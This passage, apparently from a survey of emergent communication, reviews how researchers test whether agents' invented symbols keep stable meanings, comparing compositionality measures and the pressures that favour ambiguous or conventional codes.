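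*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a similar difference with ordinary text. The agents play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds and send each other a sentence before each move. In one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the partner's message reduced expected switching between the two actions by 12.9 points compared with no message, and by 21.1 points compared with irrelevant text in the same format. The second figure is larger because the irrelevant text made switching more likely, so it was not a neutral replacement.

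They also tested every combination of message and history, giving each model a cooperative or a selfish message after a round in which its partner had or had not made the cooperative move. In all four models, the effect of the message depended on the partner's move. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing the cooperative message with the selfish one moved expected switching by 11.9 points in one direction if the partner had just cooperated, and by 24.3 points in the other direction if it had not. Averaging over both histories would have hidden most of this effect.

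The design is close to the crossed test suggested for the fruit game, but the result is probably not about the meanings of words. A promise to cooperate is less believable from someone who has just broken one, even though it means the same thing. Switching is also an indirect measure, since it records whether an agent's action is likely to change, not how the agent interpreted the message.

A test is easier to interpret when the prediction is more specific. In one task from *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), one agent tells another which table entry it needs, and the other sends back the code stored there. The researchers then replace the stored code without changing anything the first agent can see, and check whether the first agent's final answer matches the new code. Damage or confusion could make the answer wrong, but would rarely produce exactly the new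 code. A history swap on the back-pointing code has the same advantage, because we can predict from the code which answers will change and what they will change to.

With human language, a researcher can often tell which earlier turn to replace. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses a labelling scheme that separates standalone requests from follow-ups such as "Make it shorter", and records which earlier turns each follow-up refers to. Researchers can't label an invented code this way before they know what its symbols mean, so they would have to replace each earlier turn and see which replacements matter.

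Repeated reference games would suit this kind of test. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), a speaker describes images from a small set one at a time, and a listener guesses which image each description refers to. The listener guesses image l with probability L(l | C, T, u), where C is the set of images, T is the list of all earlier trials and u is the speaker's latest phrase. Since T is a separate input, a researcher can replace it and keep everything else the same. If a phrase has come to stand for one image during the game, swapping in a list where it stood for another image should make the listener guess that other image.

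## Compositionality and context-independence are different properties

A history swap requires a working pair of agents and tests one symbol at a time. Many studies instead calculate a single score for a whole code from a record of its messages, and that score usually measures compositionality. Neither a high nor a low score reliably shows whether the symbols keep their meanings.

### What the principle requires

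A language is compositional if the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the principle roughly this way. *The Case for Compositionality* (Szabó, 2008) notes that philosophers always read it with an unspoken "that's all" at the end, so nothing else may affect the meaning of the whole.

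The main argument for the principle goes back at least to Frege, who wrote around 1914 that we can understand sentences we have never heard because we can build their sense from parts that correspond to words. Thirty years earlier, he had written that words have meaning only within a complete sentence. The two ideas are compatible, according to the encyclopedia entry, because even if words get their meanings from sentences, a rule can still lead from the meanings of words back to the meaning of a sentence.

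In 1970, Richard Montague put the principle into mathematical form:

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

Here, F is a rule for joining expressions e₁ to eₖ, m gives the meaning of an expression, and G is the corresponding rule for joining meanings. If F puts a colour word in front of a shape word, G might select the things that have both that colour and that shape.

The "that's all" clause allows context to affect a sentence's meaning, but only through its words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* includes earlier conversation among the things on which the meaning of a sentence cannot directly depend. The content of "I", for example, changes with the speaker, but once that content is fixed, the sentence's words and their order determine its meaning. An invented code can therefore contain history-dependent symbols and still be compositional, as long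 as history affects a message's meaning only through its symbols.

The principle is also weaker than it sounds, because it does not restrict G. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a language automatically satisfies it if there are no synonyms and every expression has exactly one meaning. Its example is a mock French in which "le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "le chat aboie" that the cat dances, and "le chat pue" that the skunk eats. A function from these words to these meanings still exists, even if it is only a list of every sentence with its meaning. By this standard, most holistic codes are compositional too.

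Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, consider the standard definition too general to be useful for invented codes. They replace it with "naïve compositionality", which requires symbols to denote separate elements of the input independently of each other. They think researchers in the field usually have this in mind, and they cite Kottur and colleagues, who counted a code as non-compositional if a symbol's meaning depended on its context. This definition makes compositionality easier to measure but includes context-independence, so we learn nothing about agents by finding that the two go together.

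### From stable words to a compositional whole

In *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, Bogin, Geva and Berant treat context-independence and compositionality as separate properties and argue that the first leads to the second. They say the meaning of an utterance is compositional if every symbol keeps its meaning in every context and the language has several words for several properties that can occur together in one utterance. They call the second condition a mild assumption.

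The second condition is mild, but the argument needs it. In Paul Revere's lantern code, each signal has a fixed meaning, but no signal has parts, so there is nothing to compose.

Stable word meanings don't determine how those meanings combine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "the dog spoon", which at a children's party could be the spoon with a picture of a dog on it or the one that the dogs have been slobbering on. The words have the same meanings and order in both cases, but the phrase refers to different spoons. The same could happen in an invented code. Suppose r always means "red" and c always means "circle". Early in a conversation, rc describes a red circle, but after a question about position it describes a red thing next to a circle. Both symbols keep their meanings, but the meaning of the message depends directly on the history, which violates the principle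 of compositionality.

One could object that r contributes differently to the two messages, since it describes the circle in one and its neighbour in the other. On that reading of "contribution" the conclusion follows, but only because the premise then includes the assumption that words always combine in the same way. It is clearer to state that assumption as a third premise. It is reasonable for the game that Bogin and colleagues used, because their speaker describes a task by naming a mission, a number and a colour, and there is only one sensible way to combine the three.

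A language can clearly be compositional even if its symbols change meaning with context. The word "I", for example, refers to whoever is speaking. Similarly, in a code where *a* means "red" as the first symbol of a message and "circle" as the second, the meaning of *a* changes, but a rule that uses the order of the symbols still gives the meaning of every message.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the constituents of thought. They could contribute the same thing on every occasion without fully determining the meaning of the whole. They could also determine that meaning fully even if their contributions changed from one occasion to another.

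### The context-independence score

Bogin and colleagues also proposed a way to measure context-independence. In their game, a speaker and a listener see a grid of five by five squares with coloured blocks on it. Only the speaker sees the goal, for example to collect two red blocks. It sends one message of up to 20 symbols, and the listener then has to carry out the task. One pair of agents used these messages most often for collecting blocks:

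| Colour | One block | Two blocks | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2, 6 | 2, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Maroon | 4, 6 | 4, 0 | 4, 3 |
| Yellow | 7, 6 | 7, 0 | 7, 3 |
| Grey | 5, 6 | 5, 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 8, 6 | 8 | 9 |

The messages for twelve of the fifteen tasks consist of a colour symbol followed by a number symbol. The other three are irregular forms that a learner would have to memorise. In these messages, 8 always means blue, but blue is sometimes expressed without it.

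The score is

CI = (1/|C|) Σ p(vᶜ | c) · p(c | vᶜ)

C is the set of concepts, such as "red" and "two", and the sum runs over all of them. For each concept c, vᶜ is the symbol with the highest p(c | v). The first factor is high if the speaker reliably uses that symbol for the concept, and the second is high if the symbol stands for nothing else. A code with exactly one symbol for each concept scores 1. The language in the table scores 0.74.

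The record shows only which messages went with which tasks, so Bogin and colleagues estimate which symbol goes with which concept using IBM Model 1, a method from early machine translation that finds matching words in pairs of translated sentences. Suppose the record contains only the messages 2, 6 for one red block and 2, 0 for two red blocks. At the start, every match is equally likely, so the probability that "red" produces 2 is 1/3. But 2 occurs in both messages and "red" in both tasks, so the model matches "red" more strongly with 2 than with 6 or 0. The probability that "red" produces 2 rises to 1/2 after one pass through the record and 0.6 after another. As this match strengthens, so do the matches between 6 and "one" and between 0 and "two". The researchers ran the model on 1,000 games in each direction, from concepts to symbols and from symbols to concepts.

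For comparison, they gave each task a fixed random sequence of symbols. This code is perfectly consistent, since the same task always gets the same message, but it scored only 0.17, 0.12 and 0.09 in three versions of the game. A speaker that sent random symbols every time scored 0.01 to 0.03. The score is therefore low for a holistic code, as it should be, because the messages are stable as wholes but their parts are not. After learning the fixed code, listeners succeeded in almost every game with one mission, but in only 35% of games with two missions and 22% with three.

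The trained agents' average scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62, depending on the version. Some agents read messages with a recurrent network. Others used a bag of words, which averages the symbols' vectors and ignores their order, so a symbol adds the same vector wherever it appears. Like removing an answerer's memory, this removes one way a symbol's meaning could shift. Bogin and colleagues write that using a bag of words improves the score substantially, but it did so in only one of the three versions they were discussing, where the average rose from 0.50 to 0.62. In the other two, it went from 0.36 to 0.34 and from 0.29 to 0.30. Each average comes from three runs, so even the rise to 0.62 could be chance. The gain was clearer in a simpler game, where the listener judged whether two objects had the same colour and shape and the score rose from 0.27 to 0.40. In one further version, the score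 fell from 0.42 to 0.29.

A code can score low even when its meanings don't shift. If a speaker uses two symbols for "red" equally often and never uses either for anything else, both symbols have stable meanings, but "red" contributes only 1/2 × 1 to the average. Bogin and colleagues warn that the score depends on the number of symbols and concepts, so scores are comparable only between codes with the same number of each.

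### Scoring the answers in Task & Talk

Neither Bogin and colleagues nor Kottur and colleagues calculated this score for Task & Talk, but the readable code that emerged there is simple enough to score by hand. The answerer had only four symbols for twelve concepts, so the symbol 1, for example, could mean blue, triangle or one of the styles.

Take the answers alone, and suppose that all objects and tasks are equally common. The answerer always uses 1 to report blue, so p(1 | blue) = 1. But an answer of 1 is equally likely to report each of its three values, so p(blue | 1) = 1/3. The same holds for all twelve concepts, which gives

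CI = (1/12) × 12 × (1 × 1/3) = 1/3

If we instead treat each question with its answer as a single symbol, X with 1 is one unit and Y with 1 is another. There are then twelve units for twelve concepts, and each unit has one meaning, so the score is 1. The agents behave the same way in both calculations, which differ only in the researcher's choice of unit.

It is harder to see where this code is compositional. Within a pair, the question selects a list of values and the answer selects a value from that list. That satisfies the principle only in the weak sense that the mock French does, because nothing connects blue with triangle except a shared symbol, so a learner has to memorise all twelve pairs. The stronger kind of compositionality appears when pairs combine in a conversation as words do in a phrase. For example, the pairs for "red" and "square" together describe a red square. Anyone who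 knows the twelve pairs can understand all 48 combinations of values from two different attributes.

### Measures that compare messages

Topographic similarity, the most common measure of compositionality, can be computed without knowing what any symbol means. It is the rank correlation, across all pairs of objects, between how different the objects are and how different their messages are. The score is 1 if more different objects always get more different messages. The difference between two objects is usually the number of attributes on which they differ, and the difference between two messages is the number of symbols one would have to change, add or delete to turn one into the other.

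Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, introduced two more specific measures. Positional disentanglement is high if each position in a message carries information about only one attribute:

posdis = (1/L) Σ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

L is the message length, sⱼ is the symbol in position j, I is mutual information, and H is entropy. The attribute a₁ has the highest mutual information with sⱼ, and a₂ has the second highest. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement has the same form, but it uses the number of times each symbol occurs in a message, regardless of position.

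Three small codes for the same four objects show how these measures differ. The scores follow directly from the definitions.

| | Separate symbols | Shared symbols | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ac | aa | ac |
| Red square | ad | ab | bd |
| Blue circle | bc | ba | ad |
| Blue square | bd | bb | bc |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
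| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every symbol has one meaning if the two positions use separate symbols. If they share symbols, *a* means "red" in first position and "circle" in second, but topographic similarity and positional disentanglement are still perfect. A meaning that depends on position within a message is equivalent to one that depends on the turn in a conversation. Only the bag-of-symbols measure requires a symbol to mean the same thing in every position.

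In the scrambled code, the first symbol gives the shape. The second reveals nothing by itself, because c means "red" after a (circle) and "blue" after b (square). This is the equivalent of history-dependence, and positional disentanglement does detect it, with a score of 1 for the first position and 0 for the second.

The measures also give different results for real codes. Across all the languages that Chaabouni and colleagues' agents developed successfully, topographic similarity and positional disentanglement correlated at only 0.08. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement correlated at 0.38 with topographic similarity and 0.31 with positional disentanglement.

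One of these languages mixed stable and context-dependent symbols. The sender described two attributes with 100 values each, using three symbols from a vocabulary of 100. The third symbol mostly encoded one attribute and the second mostly encoded the other. When Chaabouni and colleagues kept only the third symbol and shuffled the rest, the receiver got its attribute right 89% of the time. Keeping only the second gave 68% for the other attribute. Keeping only the first gave 1% and 3% for the two attributes, but keeping it together with either of the others gave 100% on the matching attribute. Two values sometimes shared a symbol, and the first symbol distinguished them, much as the rest of a sentence tells us which kind of "bank" the speaker means. The agents described more than 99% of new combinations correctly, although positional disentanglement was only 0.70.

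In general, success on new combinations had little to do with these scores. Chaabouni and colleagues looked for a correlation between success and their three measures in 141 settings and found a significant one in only four. In the setting they examined most closely, languages that got over 98% of new combinations right had positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72. However, languages with high positional disentanglement usually did well on new combinations. Of those that scored above 0.5, 90% got more than 80% of new combinations right. The figure for topographic similarity was 11%.

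### Near-perfect scores in 2026

Agents can now develop codes through training that people once had to design by hand. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) trained agents on videos of a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing. The ball's elasticity and friction each have five possible levels. Each sender sees part of one video and sends two symbols from a vocabulary of five. A receiver has to say, from these messages alone, which of two balls is more elastic and which has more friction. During training, Kaszyński regularly replaced the receivers with new ones that had to learn the code from scratch.

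With two agents, 43 of 80 runs produced a code with positional disentanglement above 0.4. With four agents, all 80 did, and the average was 0.999. Accuracy on new combinations of elasticity and friction rose from under 80% to 98.3%. Giving a single sender a larger message vocabulary did not have the same effect.

The figure of 0.999 comes from a slightly different measure than the one in Chaabouni and colleagues' study. Kaszyński divides by the information that a position carries about its main attribute instead of by the position's entropy. A position that varies almost at random, but is very slightly related to friction and not at all to elasticity, would score close to 1 by this formula and close to 0 by the original. The high accuracy shows that the messages as a whole carry the necessary information, so this probably did not happen in most positions.

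Topographic similarity for the same codes was only 0.792, but even a perfect code can score below 1. The distance between two balls depends on how many levels apart they are, while the distance between two messages depends only on how many symbols differ. A perfect code with one symbol for each level of elasticity and one for each level of friction would score just 0.61. The four agents could score higher because they sent eight symbols between them, which allows finer differences between messages.

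Kaszyński also checked whether receivers used the positions separately. A new receiver learned to judge whether one ball's elasticity was greater than the other's friction, using messages from an already trained sender. Blanking either of the two positions that carried the relevant properties lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while blanking the other two lowered it by 0.4 and 2.9 points. This is good evidence of positive listening. But when a new network predicted the level of elasticity from a single message, it was right only 23% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Kaszyński concludes that the messages express comparisons and not absolute values. However, each sender sees only one ball, so it has nothing to compare that ball with, and a receiver can only tell which ball is more elastic if each message carries information about its own ball. The low accuracy may therefore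 be due to a fault in the new network.

Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, reached perfect scores with a different method. They first trained agents on sets of objects that shared one feature, such as a blue circle and a blue square, so the sender had to find a symbol for "blue". Then they asked the agents for phrases such as "blue triangle". On a dataset of objects with five attributes, the agents described new combinations perfectly without further training, and their context-independence score was 1.00. Agents that skipped the first step got 25% right and scored 0.03 for context-independence.

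The perfect language scored 0.05 on positional disentanglement but 0.98 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement, because its symbols had stable meanings but no fixed order. Someone who saw only the positional score would have dismissed a language that a person could read with a 50-word dictionary.

Carmeli and colleagues gave the agents a lot of help with this language. They chose the concepts, presented them one at a time, and matched the number of symbols to the number of concepts and message length to phrase length. They also tried replacing the objects with QR codes, which contain the same information but have no visible parts that correspond to concepts. Agents without the first step still succeeded 98% of the time with the QR codes, but their context-independence score was 0.01.

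Agents in both studies send messages without receiving replies. The results show that stable symbols can emerge reliably within messages, but neither study included conversations in which the symbols' meanings could change.

### When one part modifies another

In all the codes above, each part of a message narrows down the possibilities independently. A blue circle is anything that belongs to both the blue things and the circles. The philosopher Shane Steinert-Threlkeld calls a language trivially compositional if it only combines meanings by taking such overlaps, and non-trivially compositional if it also does something more complex. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) give the example of a good cook, who is not just a cook and a good person, because "good" describes a different quality in a cook than in a climber.

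They designed nine codes by hand, six of which they classed as non-trivially compositional, and tested seven measures on them. In one code, x means "box" and !x means "circle", because there are only two shapes and a circle is not a box. The symbol ! always means "not", but no set of objects corresponds to it, so a measure based on matching symbols to objects will not find a match for it. Most of the measures, including topographic similarity, positional disentanglement and the context-independence score, gave low scores to all but the simplest of the non-trivially compositional codes.

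In one of the codes that Korbak and colleagues call context-sensitive, every symbol has a stable meaning. The sender learns whether the receiver needs the colour, the shape or both, and mentions only that. For a blue square, it sends e, c or ec. The symbol e always means "blue" and c always means "square", so the sender adapts only which attributes it mentions. If the three cases are equally common, it mentions the colour of a blue object two-thirds of the time, so p(e | blue) is 2/3. This lowers the context-independence score for "blue", even though the sender uses the same symbol whenever it mentions that colour.

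Tree reconstruction error was the only measure that rated all the non-trivial codes highly. It learns a vector for each concept and a rule for combining the vectors to reproduce the agents' messages, then measures the remaining error. The result depends on which rules it is allowed to learn. With a linear rule, which multiplies each vector by a matrix and adds the results, it could distinguish compositional codes from random ones. With a small neural network, it could reproduce even random and holistic codes, so they looked compositional too. This is the mock French problem again, where every code passes if G can be anything.

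Questions and answers are non-trivially compositional almost by nature. "Yes" keeps the set of objects that the question describes and "no" keeps the rest, but neither word stands for a set on its own. Likewise, an answer of 1 in Task & Talk picks out no set until a question supplies the attribute. A measure that assumes meanings combine by overlap will therefore score a perfectly systematic dialogue too low, especially if it is computed from only one agent's messages.

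### Structure spread over several turns

*Emergent Communication with Conversational Repair* (Nikolaus, 2024) compares one-way messages with conversation. A sender describes an object with four attributes, each with four possible values, in a ten-symbol message that uses a two-symbol vocabulary. The receiver has to pick this object out of two candidates. In some games, the receiver can send back one of two feedback symbols after each symbol it receives. Nikolaus also adds noise to the channel, which replaces some of the sender's symbols with a special mark that means only "lost".

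At every level of noise, agents with feedback identified more unseen objects than agents without it. The advantage was greatest when 70% of the symbols were lost. But the agents with feedback had substantially lower topographic similarity. Nikolaus suggests that the two agents may be building meaning together as they go, which would make the sender's messages less compositional and more dependent on context.

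Feedback improved accuracy by making descriptions more likely to get through a noisy channel. Without noise, both kinds of agent did about equally well on unseen objects, so the gain in accuracy does not show that a less compositional code is better at describing new objects.

In the run that Nikolaus analysed, feedback had almost no correlation with noise, so the agents were not using it to report lost symbols. Early in a conversation, the receiver tended to repeat the symbol it had just received, as a kind of acknowledgement. Its feedback also depended on the two candidates, which only the receiver could see. When Nikolaus trained receivers to use feedback only to report lost symbols, they did better than receivers without feedback but worse than those that had developed their own code.

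If feedback tells the sender something about the candidates, the sender may be leaving out attributes that both candidates share. The same object then gets different messages on different occasions, and topographic similarity falls even if no symbol changes its meaning. Nikolaus switched off the noise to calculate the score, but the receiver's feedback still influenced the sender's messages.

Topographic similarity can mislead by scoring a code whose symbols change meaning as more compositional than one whose symbols are stable. Suppose the receiver first requests either the colour or the shape of one of four objects, and the sender replies with *a* for red, *b* for blue, *c* for circle or *d* for square. Each object gets each request equally often. All four symbols are stable, but the topographic similarity of the replies is only about 0.11, because a red circle is sometimes *a* and sometimes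 *c*. If the sender instead uses only *a* and *b*, so that *a* means "red" after a colour request and "circle" after a shape request, the score rises to about 0.20.

Both codes get a perfect score if a researcher calculates the score separately for each request and counts only the requested attribute. This recovers the structure that the pooled score misses, but the researcher still has to compare what the symbol *a* means after each request to distinguish the two codes.

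Such a comparison would take more work with Nikolaus's agents. Nine of the receiver's ten feedback symbols arrive in time to influence the sender, so there are 512 possible feedback sequences for only 256 objects, and nobody knows in advance what the receiver is requesting with any of them. A researcher could run a history swap on the sender by flipping one feedback symbol at a time. Repeating this for many objects would show whether a sender's symbol still separates the same objects after different feedback, or whether the sender has merely moved on to another attribute.

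## What pushes agents toward shifting or stable meanings

The fixed code, the turn code and the back-pointing code all succeed every time, so reward alone does not favour the fixed code over the other two. Which of these codes agents adopt depends on other pressures, such as the burden of a large vocabulary or the arrival of new learners.

### Why efficient codes look ambiguous

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that if context gives listeners any information about what a speaker means, an efficient code will look ambiguous to anyone who sees it without the context. They disagree with the linguist Noam Chomsky, who has cited ambiguity as a sign that language isn't well designed for communication.

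Their argument uses entropy, which here is the average number of bits a listener needs to identify the intended meaning M:

H(M) = −Σ P(m) · log₂ P(m)

An informative context C lowers this number, so H(M | C) < H(M). If a speaker sends all H(M) bits, some of them repeat what the listener already knows from the context. Sending only H(M | C) bits avoids this repetition, but an outsider who lacks the context can't recover the missing part.

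When a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square are all equally likely, identifying one of them takes 2 bits. If earlier turns have established the colour in half of all conversations and the shape in the other half, and both agents remember what they established, 1 more bit is enough.

The sender could supply that bit with four symbols, for "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", or with only two. In the two-symbol code, *a* means "circle" and *b* means "square" when the colour is already known, and *a* means "red" and *b* means "blue" when the shape is already known. Both codes work perfectly for a receiver that remembers the conversation. An outsider who sees only the latest symbol lacks 1 bit under the four-symbol code and 1.5 bits under the two-symbol code.

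Both codes leave out what the receiver already knows, but only the two-symbol code has shifting meanings, which let it use a smaller vocabulary. The entropy argument is therefore a reason to omit information, but not a reason to change what any symbol means.

Piantadosi and colleagues argue separately that reusing words saves effort. Some words are easier to use than others because they are short, common or easy to pronounce. If two meanings rarely occur in the same context, they can share the easier word. Easier words should then have more meanings. In databases of English, German and Dutch, shorter words and more frequent words did have more homophones. Length is the better evidence, because having more meanings gives people more occasions to use a word, which raises its frequency. The effect of length remained when the researchers controlled for frequency.

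The argument assumes that speaker and listener share a code, can both use the context, and can easily work out what a word means. It also assumes that using words takes effort. Most neural agents face no penalty for sending a symbol, and all symbols are equally easy to send, so a researcher who wants to see this pressure has to add it. Kottur and colleagues did so by cutting the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols for twelve values, which forced it to reuse symbols.

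### Leaving out what the context supplies

Winters, Kirby and Smith (2018), in *Contextual predictability shapes signal autonomy*, tested the effect of context by having pairs of people communicate in an artificial language, one always as sender and the other always as receiver. The researchers varied whether the sender could see the options the receiver had to choose from, and whether the same feature always distinguished those options.

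When the sender saw the options and the useful feature stayed the same, the languages came to rely heavily on context. For example, if the options in each round always shared a colour, senders left colour out of their signals. When the context was less predictable, senders preferred to mention every feature that might matter. Winters and colleagues explain the difference with a blue square. A sender can call it "the square" when it is next to a blue circle, or "the blue one" when it is next to a red square. A sender who can't see the other object has to say "the blue square" to be safe.

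An outsider would learn less from the shorter signals, but their meanings may not have shifted. For example, a signal that people use for squares of every colour means "square" in every round.

Neural agents can leave out even more. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) trained agents that moved around a flat world and told each other which landmark to go to or look at. With several landmarks and actions, the agents developed a symbol for each landmark colour and each action. With only one possible action, they never developed a symbol for it. If that action were "go", their language would have no word for it, even though every message would tell a partner to go somewhere.

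The alternatives in view can also affect which word an agent chooses. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) first taught agents English colour names from a record of human games, then trained them further with reward. Each game showed three colours. After the first stage, two agents called the same patch "green" beside grey and blue but "olive" beside two other greens. This is adaptive choice, since both words can keep their meanings. Agents that saw all three colours in both stages used more specific words when the colours were harder to tell apart, but the effect was only about a quarter as strong as in people.

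The contexts agents saw in training also affected how broadly they used a word. Agents trained on very different colours used "pink" for a wider range of shades than agents trained on similar ones. This difference in meaning developed over thousands of games, so it wouldn't make "pink" change meaning partway through a conversation.

### One signal for several objects

A signal can also stand for several unrelated objects and still succeed every time. Suppose a receiver always sees two objects of different sizes. The signals "the bigger one" and "the smaller one" are then enough to identify any target, however many objects exist in the world. The receiver can score each object by size and pick the highest or lowest, without working out what the sender had in mind.

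With three objects in view, three signals can identify any of four objects:

| Signal | What the receiver picks |
|---|---|
| a | the apple, or the drum if there is no apple |
| b | the boot, or the drum if there is no boot |
| c | the cup, or the drum if there is no cup |

One of the four objects is always missing, and its signal refers to the drum instead. Each signal therefore has two possible referents, but the receiver never makes a mistake, and its rule for each signal never changes. The sender, however, has to see which object is missing.

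*Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* describes simulations in which neural agents could develop codes of this type. The nine objects combined three shapes with three colours. In each game, the sender sent a ten-bit signal, and the receiver had to pick the target from three random objects. The paper distinguishes three degrees of access to the context: neither agent takes the other objects into account, only the sender does, or both do. The researchers simulated the first two.

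In both cases, the receiver scored each visible object separately against the signal and usually chose the best match. It could not use one object to interpret a signal about another. The context affected its choice only by limiting which objects it could pick.

The researchers also penalised large vocabularies. The agents' training maximised

fitness = accuracy − p · V

where p sets the size of the penalty and V measures vocabulary. V is not a count of words. It is based on the entropy of each bit in the signal, so it is low if most bits rarely change. The published formula averages over the ten bits, but the reported values, some of them above 4, fit a sum.

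Without a penalty, both types of sender reached almost 100% accuracy, and every signal pointed to one object. The sender that saw all three objects often used several signals for the same target, but these were synonyms. Access to the context was therefore not enough to make the code ambiguous. With a penalty, the averages over ten runs were:

| Sender sees | Penalty p | Accuracy | Vocabulary V | Best guess from the signal alone |
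|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.05 | 99.9% | 2.55 | 100% |
| Target only | 0.1 | 93.7% | 1.94 | 78% |
| All three objects | 0.05 | 97.3% | 2.09 | 84% |
| All three objects | 0.1 | 88.8% | 1.44 | 49% |

The last column shows how often an outsider could name the target if any of the nine objects were possible. In the bottom row, an outsider would be right about half the time, while the receiver was right almost 90% of the time. In nine of that row's ten runs, four signals made up more than 99% of those the sender used. In one run, one of the four covered all triangles, and another covered red circles, yellow squares and sometimes green circles or green squares.

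Even a sender that sees only the target can use some ambiguous signals with little loss of accuracy. If two of the nine objects share a signal and one is the target, the other is in view only a quarter of the time, and the receiver then has an even chance of choosing correctly. The signal therefore works 87.5% of the time. A code with seven signals, two of which cover two objects each, would be 94.4% accurate, and an outsider would guess right 77.8% of the time. Those figures are very close to the ones in the second row, so the agents may well have found such a code.

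A sender that sees the context can reuse signals more. If a sender divides nine objects among four signals without looking at the context, the receiver can be right at most 84% of the time, less than the 88.8% in the bottom row. But seeing the context made almost no difference to the agents' fitness. At the lower penalty, fitness was 0.872 for the sender that saw only the target and 0.869 for the one that saw everything. At the higher penalty, it was 0.743 and 0.744. The sender that saw everything had a smaller vocabulary but made more mistakes.

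It could have done much better, because an extension of the apple-and-drum code identifies any of nine objects without error using four signals, which would give a fitness of at least 0.80 at the higher penalty. The simulations show that pressure on vocabulary makes agents reuse signals, but the results understate how well an ambiguous code can work.

A vocabulary penalty can also make a code more consistent. At the lower penalty, the sender that saw only the target cut its vocabulary from 4.25 to 2.55 without any ambiguity. Mordatch and Abbeel used a penalty that favoured symbols the agents used often, and their agents largely settled on one symbol for each concept. A strict limit on the number of symbols worked less well, because training got stuck on codes that merged different concepts. Pressure to use fewer symbols seems to remove synonyms when there are symbols to spare, and to make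 unrelated meanings share a symbol when there aren't.

### New learners and changing partners

An agent that always talks to the same partner can use whatever code the two have developed, but in a population, other agents have to understand the code too. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* examines how this requirement affects the code.

Its agents play in random pairs. Both see the same scene, and the speaker sends one of 100 symbols to indicate one image. If the listener chooses correctly, the speaker becomes more likely to repeat its choice of symbol. After each game, the listener learns which image was correct and learns to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. In most experiments, agents take turns as speaker and listener. For comparison, some populations trained without imitation, and in others half the agents only spoke and half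 only listened.

They measured conventionality, the probability that two randomly chosen agents would use the same symbol for the same image in the same scene. If eight agents out of ten say *a* and two say *b*, for instance, it is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or 64%. These are the results for ten agents after two million games with ten celebrity photographs in each scene:

| Population | Success | Conventionality | Symbols covering 95% of use |
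|---|---|---|---|
| Changing roles, imitation | 97.4% | 82.7% | 36 |
| Changing roles, no imitation | 98.6% | 68.4% | 77 |
| Fixed roles, no imitation | 88.5% | 13.8% | 62 |

Changing roles made the biggest difference. Even after populations with fixed roles trained for much longer and reached 95% success, their conventionality was only 16%. Agents with changing roles and imitation reached 74% at the same level of success. Adding imitation to the fixed roles raised conventionality only from 13.8% to 18.9%.

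But switching roles doesn't guarantee a shared code, since the partners in the fruit game switched roles and still used different codes. The 2026 agents have an extra reason to converge because they use the same internal representation of a symbol for speaking and listening. When an agent learns to understand a symbol, it also changes how it uses that symbol.

Conventionality can be low even when symbols keep their meanings. The listeners received only the scene and the symbol and could not tell who was speaking. If a symbol's meaning had depended on the speaker, the listeners would often have chosen wrongly. The speakers relied on different subsets of the vocabulary, so many of their symbols were probably synonyms.

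High conventionality also doesn't mean that symbols are stable, because the measure compares agents only within the same scene. When the agents had two symbols, conventionality was above 90%, and 19.8% of the time they found the right photograph among ten. Two symbols can point to at most two photographs in a scene, so the highest possible score is 20%. The agents came so close to this limit that their symbols must have worked much like "the oldest" and "the youngest", which pick out someone different in each group. Agents can all agree on such a convention even though what each symbol refers to depends on the other photographs in the scene.

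Agents with changing roles also kept their vocabulary small without a penalty. They settled on 31 to 35 regularly used symbols whether 35 or 500 were available. When agents with fixed roles had 500 symbols available instead of 35, the number they regularly used grew from 30 to 64, and conventionality fell to 6%.

Larger populations did not make the language noticeably more conventional. In a simpler game with two objects, conventionality was 91.2% with 10 agents, 91.6% with 100 and 92.0% with 1,000, after the same average number of games per agent. Success fell slightly, from 99.0% to 95.9%. How often agents changed partners mattered more. In a population of 100, success fell as the same two agents played more games in a row, perhaps because they adapted too closely to each other.

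To test how easy the languages were to learn, the researchers trained populations of 100 agents on a colour game with different amounts of imitation. Once a population reached 95% success, they added a new listener. The listener needed about 10,000 games on average to reach the same level if the population had learned without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 if it had learned with the most imitation. The more conventional languages also used fewer symbols, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from agreement between agents and how much from having fewer symbols to learn.

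This experiment shows that newcomers learn a conventional language faster, but not that they make a language more conventional. Cogswell and colleagues' work on Task & Talk comes closer to showing this, since replacing agents improved the code's performance on new combinations.

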